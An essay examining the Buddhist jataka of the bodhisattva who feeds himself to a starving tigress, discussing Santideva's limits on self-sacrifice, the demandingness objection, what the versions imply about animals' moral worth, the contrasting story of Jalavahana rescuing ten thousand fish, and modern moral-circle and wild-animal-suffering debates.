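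Santideva also sets limits, two of which Harris (2015) summarises in *Demandingness, Well-Being and the Bodhisattva Path*: beginners should start by giving away vegetables, which will prepare their minds for greater sacrifices later, and bodhisattvas must not give up their lives until they have perfected generosity.

The verse behind the second rule (5.87) is less clear than this. In the translation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, whether to give one's life depends on the recipient's compassion. One should not die "for someone whose disposition to compassion is not as pure", but should die for someone whose compassion is comparable, because then there is no overall loss. Harris works mainly from a different translation, and the translators evidently disagree about whose compassion Santideva means.

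If the rule is about the giver, the bodhisattva may give his life to the tigress as long as he is advanced enough. If it is about the receiver, he probably shouldn't, because a tigress about to eat her cubs can hardly match his compassion.

Some of the heroes' sacrifices are hard to justify even under the more permissive reading. In the Golden Light, the Buddha says that when he was Mahasattva he was not yet completely free of desire, anger and ignorance. The hero of the Sinhalese version has barely begun his career as a bodhisattva and would clearly break the rule.

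The storytellers did not have to agree with Santideva, and he himself praised past bodhisattvas who gave away parts of their bodies. But he also thought the body was worth protecting as long as it could support spiritual practice and help others. When it no longer could, it might still feed carnivorous animals, which is much more sensible than giving a tiger a body that can still do good.

Some Buddhists wanted to do what the heroes of these stories had done. Matsumura translates a biography of Fasheng in which five hundred monks and laypeople from many places stand before a statue of the future Buddha Maitreya in the northwest and vow to sacrifice their lives. The Chinese text seems to include Fasheng among them. He went home and probably lived for about another forty years, so if he did make the vow, he did not carry it out soon.

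*Animals in Medieval Chinese Biographies of Buddhist Monks* quotes a story about the monk Deshan, whose guest had hidden under the bed from a tiger. Deshan asked the tiger whether the guest's flesh was tastier than his own, took off his clothes and offered himself. The tiger got up and left for good. The story is close to the jataka, except that Deshan wanted to save a person from a tiger and didn't have to die. It comes from a collection of biographies of monks, so it is better evidence for what Buddhists admired than for what happened.

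Even people who admired such deeds had trouble finding a rule that allowed them. James Benn, in *Where text meets flesh* (1998), found only two surviving Chinese scriptures that endorse burning the body as a practice for monks and nuns. Both are apocryphal, meaning that Chinese authors wrote them and passed them off as Indian. In the tenth century, the eminent monk Yanshou used passages from both to defend self-immolation. He would have had less need of these scriptures if stories like the tigress jataka had been enough to authorize the practice for ordinary monks.

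Yijing, the pilgrim who translated the Golden Light, firmly opposed such imitation. In his record of monastic life in India and Southeast Asia, he criticised monks who burned their bodies. He argued that the scriptures' examples were for lay bodhisattvas, while monks had to keep the monastic code, which forbids suicide. He was writing mainly about burning, but his argument applies equally to monks who feed themselves to animals.

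### Is it a duty?

This raises what philosophers call the demandingness objection, that a moral view is wrong if it asks too much of people. Harris considers whether Santideva's bodhisattva ideal is open to this objection, and Amod Lele, in *Does Śāntideva’s theory make demands?*, replies to him. Both discuss the ideal in general rather than the tigress, but her story is a good test case.

Harris discusses views that require people to sacrifice their own well-being unfairly. A monk who seeks only his own release from rebirth makes no such sacrifice, because he gives up family and money for something better. A bodhisattva does seem to make one, because he puts off that release for countless lives and suffers through them. Most Mahayana authors avoid the objection that this is unfair by leaving the path optional. Santideva, however, argues that everyone dislikes suffering equally, so nobody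 has a reason to put their own first. Harris takes this to mean that we all ought to become bodhisattvas.

Santideva cannot use some of the usual replies to the objection that morality demands too much. The philosopher Peter Singer accepts that morality demands a great deal and that most people will fall short, but Santideva wants everybody to succeed. Other philosophers lower the standard so that a good enough effort will do, but a bodhisattva who did that would abandon the vow to free all beings.

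Harris sees the Buddhist solution as changing the person. People who no longer believe in an enduring self stop clinging to their own interests and can care about strangers as a parent cares about a child. Harris quotes the Buddhist philosopher Vasubandhu on bodhisattvas: "Since they desire the welfare of others, it is their own welfare." A fit former firefighter would lose less than most of us by entering a burning house to rescue a child, so it is fairer to expect her to do it. On this account, mental training similarly reduces how much a bodhisattva loses by making sacrifices.

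Aryasura's ascetic fits this description well, since he cannot enjoy himself while another suffers and is delighted at the thought of dying for others. But much of the joy that Harris describes comes from seeing others freed, and the ascetic dies before the tigress eats, so he never sees his wish fulfilled.

A more serious problem is that the reply covers only the well-being of the person making the sacrifice. Mahasattva's mother, who has had none of this training, bears much of the harm. Harris also concedes that the full Buddhist version depends on two controversial claims. One is about how losing the belief in a self affects people. The other is that subtle suffering pervades ordinary life, including family and career, so people lose less by giving these up than it seems.

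Lele doubts that Santideva needs a defence, because Santideva isn't demanding anything. He argues at length against blaming people, and his usual terms are closer to "good" and "bad" than to "right" and "wrong". He recommends the bodhisattva's life to anyone who knows what is good for them. Someone who avoids it is unwise and will suffer for it, but has not broken a rule. If that seems unfair, Santideva is only describing an unfair world. Harris answered in the comments that Santideva thinks it irrational to put oneself first, which already tells us what we ought to do and still looks like a lot to ask.

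Another of Santideva's works, the *Siksasamuccaya*, counts against Lele's view. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bodhisattva who fails even for a moment to work against the suffering of all beings commits a "downfall", a breach of an earlier commitment. This is an extremely strict duty, but Santideva addresses the passage to people who have taken the bodhisattva vow. Lele may therefore be right about the decision to take the vow but wrong about what a bodhisattva must do afterwards.

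The heroes are closer to people who have taken the bodhisattva vow. They have a duty to make the sacrifice, though they imposed it on themselves. Aryasura's ascetic talks about his duty, and Aryasura mentions the "excessive engagements" to which the ascetic had bound himself. Candanamati is keeping an old promise.

The bodhisattva doesn't owe the tigress his life, or at least she never claims it. *The gift of the body and the gift of dharma* (Ohnuma, 1998) describes heroes who give their bodies to "whomever requests it", and counts Mahasattva among them, although his tigress requests nothing.

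Santideva probably treats the bodhisattva path as neither obligatory nor supererogatory (good but beyond what duty requires) for someone who has made no such promise. Lele suggests that the path as a whole is supererogatory, but that doesn't quite fit with calling people unwise if they avoid it. A sensible person can turn down a supererogatory act, whereas on Lele's account nobody who understood their own good would turn down the path.

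On either reading of his verse, however, an ordinary admirer of the story would be wrong to feed himself to a tigress and should start by giving away vegetables.

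## What does the story say about how much animals matter?

Someone who dies for a tigress presumably thinks that she matters morally, which means only that her suffering gives people a reason to help her. He need not think that her life is worth as much as a human's, which is a much stronger claim. The claim that a human may, or even should, die to save animals is separate from both. A man can give up his life for something worth less, just as he can give away his money, so a storyteller can approve of the sacrifice without thinking that tigers and humans are equal.

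All the main versions support the claim that animals matter. In the translation at Ancient Buddhist Texts, Aryasura's ascetic is shaken by compassion when he sees the suffering of "his fellow-creature". Mahasattva wants to save the tigress's life. In the *Sutra of the Wise and the Foolish*, as Ohnuma translates it, the Buddha says that he saved the lives of the tigress and her cubs "and made them happy". Chinese readers also found a warning about killing cattle in the preface to Yijing's Golden Light. According to 84000, the preface tells how the sutra saved a ruler named Zhang Judao from going to hell for slaughtering cattle for a feast.

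None of these versions treats a tiger's life as equal to a man's. The Golden Light comes closest, because the Buddha is willing to stay in hell for any being and makes no exception for animals. The storytellers all admire the hero for dying, but it's less clear that they would expect anyone else to do the same. Mahasattva tells his brothers that giving up one's body is hard for people like them, "who have small minds", though not for "supreme beings" devoted to others. That makes the sacrifice admirable in an exceptional person rather than a duty for everybody. Aryasura's ascetic and Candanamati do think they have a duty, but they chose to take it on.

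### An objection that nobody makes

The best evidence that the storytellers recognised no species boundary is that their characters never dismiss the tigress as just an animal. When Aryasura's ascetic looks for excuses to ignore her, he can think only of selfishness and powerlessness. Mahasattva's eldest brother thinks that giving up one's body would be difficult, and Candanamati's teacher worries about his pupil's youth.

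Some European philosophers would have objected to the heroes' sacrifice. *Illuminating Community* (2018) describes how the Stoics put animals outside "the circle of justice" because they can't form a grammatical sentence. None of the heroes treats the tigress's lack of language as a reason not to help her.

Aryasura's ascetic even credits the tigress with something like a moral life. He says hunger has made her break "love's law", and he blames the self-love that makes a mother want to eat her young. He wants to save her from killing the cubs as well as save the cubs, so he seems to think the killing would harm her too.

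At least a century after Aryasura, Santideva turned this kind of impartiality into an argument. Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, in *The Śāntideva Passage*, translate the relevant verses of the *Bodhicaryavatara* (8.90–103), which run roughly as follows:

1. Everyone wants happiness and dislikes suffering in the same way, so what is so special about me that I protect only myself?
2. I might answer that other people's suffering doesn't hurt me. But my future body's suffering doesn't hurt me now either, and I still guard against that.
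3. A person is a series of moments and a collection of parts, like an army. There is no real owner for the suffering to belong to.
4. Without owners, nothing marks off one suffering from another, so we should relieve suffering simply because it is suffering.
5. Everyone agrees that suffering is worth relieving, and if we should relieve any of it, we should relieve all of it.

Santideva doesn't mention the tigress here, although he probably knew the Golden Light, since the *Siksasamuccaya* includes two extracts from it. But his argument covers her, because if suffering has no owner, it doesn't belong to any species either. He makes the point more directly in verse 94, where he says he should help others "because they are sentient beings, as I am a sentient being".

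The step from *anatman*, the Buddhist doctrine that there is no enduring self, to caring about everyone is weaker than it looks. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, argues that it leaves Santideva in a dilemma. If he accepts that people have selves in the everyday sense, then my close ties to my own future self give me a reason to put that self first. If he stresses that the everyday self is a fiction, it's unclear why I should care about anybody's future, including my own.

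Santideva replies that everyone agrees suffering is worth preventing. Harris answers that people may agree only because they believe they and those they love will continue to exist. If they lost that belief, some might stop caring altogether. Harris concludes that understanding no-self may help people become bodhisattvas without giving them a compelling reason to do so, and that the verses may be a meditation exercise rather than a proof.

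The history of the text partly supports this. Priest and colleagues report that the verses on ownerless suffering seem to have been added later, and that whoever revised the poem moved part of the passage into the chapter on meditation. An older version relies more on the idea that beings belong to one world as a hand and a foot belong to one body. But they add that Buddhists often meditate on arguments, so the passage could be both an argument and a meditation.

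Harris's objection seems right, but it weakens the case for self-sacrifice more than the case for animals. It lets an egoist reject the argument, but someone who already cares about human strangers is not an egoist and needs some other reason not to care about tigers. Harris cites Barbra Clayton's comparison of Santideva's reasoning with arguments against discrimination, in which anyone who treats two cases differently has to point to a relevant difference. Even people who firmly believe in the self would have to do this to justify treating animals differently from humans.

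Santideva's challenge is about suffering, not the value of lives, so it gives a good reason to help the tigress but a much weaker one to die for her. Starvation may hurt a tigress as much as it hurts a man, but it doesn't follow that her death is as bad as his. And if all suffering counts equally, the grief of Mahasattva's parents must count too.

### Tigers or disciples?

Some versions identify the animals with people in later lives, which makes them seem rather less like animals. In the *Golden Light*, the tigress is reborn as the Buddha's aunt, and her cubs as his disciples. The *Wise and the Foolish* begins with two young thieves facing execution. Their mother begs for help, and the Buddha saves them, takes them in as monks and teaches them until they are free from rebirth. When Ananda marvels at their luck, the Buddha explains that he has helped all three before, when the mother was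 a tigress and the thieves were her cubs.

In the 1998 article on the gift of the body, Ohnuma argues that this pattern is deliberate. In one group of these stories, the bodhisattva's body stands for the dharma, the Buddha's teaching, and the beings he saves with his flesh are the ones he later saves by preaching. Five tiger cubs, five shipwrecked merchants, five woodcutters and five flesh-eating spirits all turn out to be the five monks who first received his teaching.

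The storytellers also turn religious metaphors into events. Buddhists often compare the dharma to a raft that carries people across the ocean of rebirth, and the shipwrecked merchants reach land by clinging to their leader's corpse. Mahasattva calls his own body a raft too. On this reading, cubs in danger from their own mother represent the suffering of everyone trapped in rebirth, and the tigress's meal represents a sermon. Ohnuma suggests that the storytellers wanted the gore to make the gift feel like a great sacrifice, because preaching seems to require none from a serene Buddha.

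This explains the *Wise and the Foolish* very well, since the Buddha compares the two rescues there. It fits the *Golden Light* slightly less well. If Hino is right that the chapter originally had seven cubs, the pattern of five came later, although all seven were also disciples. It doesn't apply to Aryasura's version, in which the tigress is only a tigress.

Even where the reading works, it doesn't make the animals irrelevant. A metaphor has to start from something listeners already accept. If they had thought it pointless to feed a starving animal, feeding the tigress would have been a poor metaphor for the Buddha's greatest gift.

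Ohnuma also notes that the recipient in these stories is usually "not particularly worthy", which makes the giver look more generous, and lists the tigress alongside a hunter, some cannibal spirits and an evil brahmin. This is harder to reconcile with equality. The British Sanskrit scholar A. B. Keith complained in 1920 about the "disproportion" between what Aryasura's heroes give up and what they save. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, quotes this as an example of Western condescension, but the storytellers may well have agreed with Keith about the disproportion and considered it the point of the stories. Species alone doesn't explain the disproportion, though, because the hunter and the brahmin are human, and the hunter's benefactor is an elephant.

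The storytellers also lose interest in the tigers quickly. Aryasura never says whether the cubs survived, and in the Golden Light none of the mourners asks what will happen to the tigress.

When the bodhisattva fed the tigers, he helped them as animals rather than as the humans they would become. He gave the tigress meat, which would not help her as a future nun, and neither Aryasura's ascetic nor Mahasattva thinks about who she might be in a later life. The contrast is less sharp for someone who believes in rebirth, because the cub and the monk are stages in one series of lives. Being a tiger is then a temporary condition, a bit like being a child.

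That is a good reason to take a tiger's suffering seriously, but it doesn't make a tiger's life as valuable as a human's. *Enlightenment for the Dear Animals* describes a sanctuary where people lead rescued animals round a stupa and recite mantras for them. Most of the Tibetan Buddhists the paper quotes on the subject believed that ordinary animals must be reborn as humans before they can reach enlightenment. Anyone who believes this has a reason to value a human's life more highly than an animal's, even while taking great care of animals.

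### One man for eight tigers

The sacrifice might still be worthwhile if it saves enough animals. The hero's death saves only the cubs if the tigress would otherwise eat them and live, but it saves her as well if they would all starve. The table gives the number of tigers saved in each case, and the fraction of a human life that each tiger's life would have to be worth for their combined value to equal the hero's.

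| Cubs | Version | Saved if she would eat them and live | Break-even value | Saved if all would starve | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | *Wise and the Foolish* | 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Five | Golden Light in Sanskrit | 5 | 1/5 | 6 | 1/6 |
| Seven | Golden Light in Chinese; Fasheng | 7 | 1/7 | 8 | 1/8 |

So a person could approve of the exchange and still think that a man is worth several tigers. But these figures overstate the case for the sacrifice, because they assume that one meal will be enough. If the meal had only a one-in-three chance of keeping the tigress and her five cubs alive, he would save two tigers on average, and each would have to be worth at least half a man for the exchange to be justified. The figures also leave out his family's grief and any good he might have done by living.

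No hero in these versions weighs the number of tigers he would save against his own life. Aryasura doesn't say how many cubs there are, and his ascetic's reasoning would be the same if there were only one, so it would be a mistake to treat the ascetic as an early utilitarian.

Anyone who counts the tigers saved should also count the animals they eat. If the tigress recovers and kills one deer a week, after eight weeks she will have killed as many animals as the hero saved in the most favourable row of the table, and the cubs will soon be hunting too. If a deer's life is worth as much as a tiger's, the sacrifice leads to far more animal deaths than it prevents. The ascetic won't take meat from another creature's body, but he doesn't consider that feeding the tigress his own body will help her go on killing other animals. The Golden Light mentions herds of deer nearby, but only when the shaking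 earth frightens them.

An earlier verse in Aryasura's story suggests a possible answer. The ascetic's calm seems to enter the hearts of the fierce animals around him, so that they stop injuring one another and "live like ascetics". If the saved tigress joined them, she would be no danger to the deer. But the verse also makes the objection worse, because the peace comes from the ascetic, who is about to die. Nor does it explain what a peaceful tiger would eat. Aryasura hedges the verse with "it seems", and he probably meant it as a compliment to the ascetic rather than a claim about tigers.

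Later Buddhists told stories in which the tiger reforms. Chen (2018) describes medieval Chinese accounts of eminent monks who tamed and converted violent tigers through wisdom and compassion, at a time when population growth was bringing villagers into more frequent contact with tigers. Chen treats these accounts as a way of presenting monks as saints, so they are poor evidence about tigers. But they present a solution to predation, whereas the tigress's benefactors only feed her.

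### The man who saved ten thousand fish

In the Golden Light, the chapter just before the tigress story describes a much more practical rescue. In 84000's translation, Jalavahana, a merchant's son who has cured a whole kingdom of disease, sees dogs, jackals and crows hurrying towards a nearly dry lake where ten thousand fish are dying. He cuts branches to shade the fish, then follows the dry riverbed and finds that someone has diverted the river over a cliff to get the fish. He realises that not even a thousand people could put the river back.

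So he asks the king for twenty elephants, saying he wants to save those born as animals "just as I did for human beings." He borrows a hundred leather bags and carries enough water to refill the lake. The fish keep following him, and he realizes they are hungry, so he sends his son home on the fastest elephant to collect all the food in the house. Finally, he stands knee-deep in the lake and teaches the fish about the causes of suffering. When they die, they are reborn as gods, and they shower him with pearls while he sleeps after a drunken feast.

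Jalavahana, like Mahasattva, is the Buddha in a former life. He does nearly everything that the tigress's benefactors fail to do. He looks for the cause of the problem, asks a king for help and sends for food, and he saves far more animals without dying. He gives the fish water and food before he preaches to them, so he helps them both as animals and as beings with future lives.

The chapter has the opposite problem with predators, because Jalavahana saves the prey and leaves the jackals hungry. But it gives much better support than the tigress story to the claim that animals matter, since Jalavahana explicitly puts their rescue beside his work for humans. He is also a better model for anyone who wants to act on that claim. Whoever compiled the sutra evidently saw no need to choose between the two rescues, because the next chapter begins with "Moreover" and says that bodhisattvas also give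 away their bodies.

### The tigress in modern writing

Philosophers who write about the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts, seem to have made little use of the tigress story. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the concept to Peter Singer's 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*. The essay discusses whether someone's circle depends on their beliefs about animals or their behaviour towards them. Aryasura's ascetic includes the tigress in his circle by both measures. The tale's closing lines recommend it for sermons on faith and compassion, but do not include any specific request on behalf of animals.

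Jeff Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) takes up very similar questions. In Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2025), Sebo says the book is about which beings matter "for their own sakes" and what follows from that. New Books Network's *Jeff Sebo, "The Moral Circle"* lists the book's questions as which nonhumans matter, how much they matter and what we owe them. The tigress would be a good test case for all three, but that description doesn't mention her.

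*The Buddhist and the Ethicist* is a book of conversations between Singer and the Taiwanese Buddhist nun Shih Chao-Hwei. In Responsability's *#22 Peter Singer*, Singer compares the bodhisattva ideal to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and recalls Shih joking that he was a kind of secular bodhisattva. Australian Book Review describes Shih's argument, made about embryos, that killing a living thing takes away its chances to end its own suffering. The same argument would protect a tiger cub, but neither remark is about the tigress story. Singer's comparison suits Jalavahana much better than it suits the tigress story, since Jalavahana saved ten thousand lives using only some elephants and his family's food.

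The story also bears on the debate about wild animal suffering. According to Encyclopedia.pub, some animal rights writers think people should avoid harming wild animals but shouldn't interfere with natural harms. Their critics reply that it is discrimination to refuse an animal the help one would give a human. The ascetic interferes with a natural harm, since the tigress is starving and nobody has wronged her. Jalavahana's fish needed rescuing because somebody had diverted their river, so even someone who opposes interfering with natural harms could approve of that rescue.

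The clearest modern use of the tigress story is in the Tricycle essay that quotes Keith. The essay attributes a "cross-species compassion" to the jatakas and the same spirit to environmental activists, such as a man who chained himself to a boulder in 1979 to stop a dam in California. It also repeats a legend, recorded by the Tibetan historian Taranatha in 1608, that Aryasura himself met a starving tigress and gave her his body after writing seventy verses in his own blood.

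The comparison with activists is loose, because most of the people in the essay were protecting forests or rivers, whereas the ascetic is trying to save a few particular animals. The retelling in Tricycle also makes the story more appealing to modern readers. Its hero reasons that other meat would "perpetuate the round of pain and suffering", and its cubs survive. Neither detail appears in Speyer's translation of Aryasura's version.
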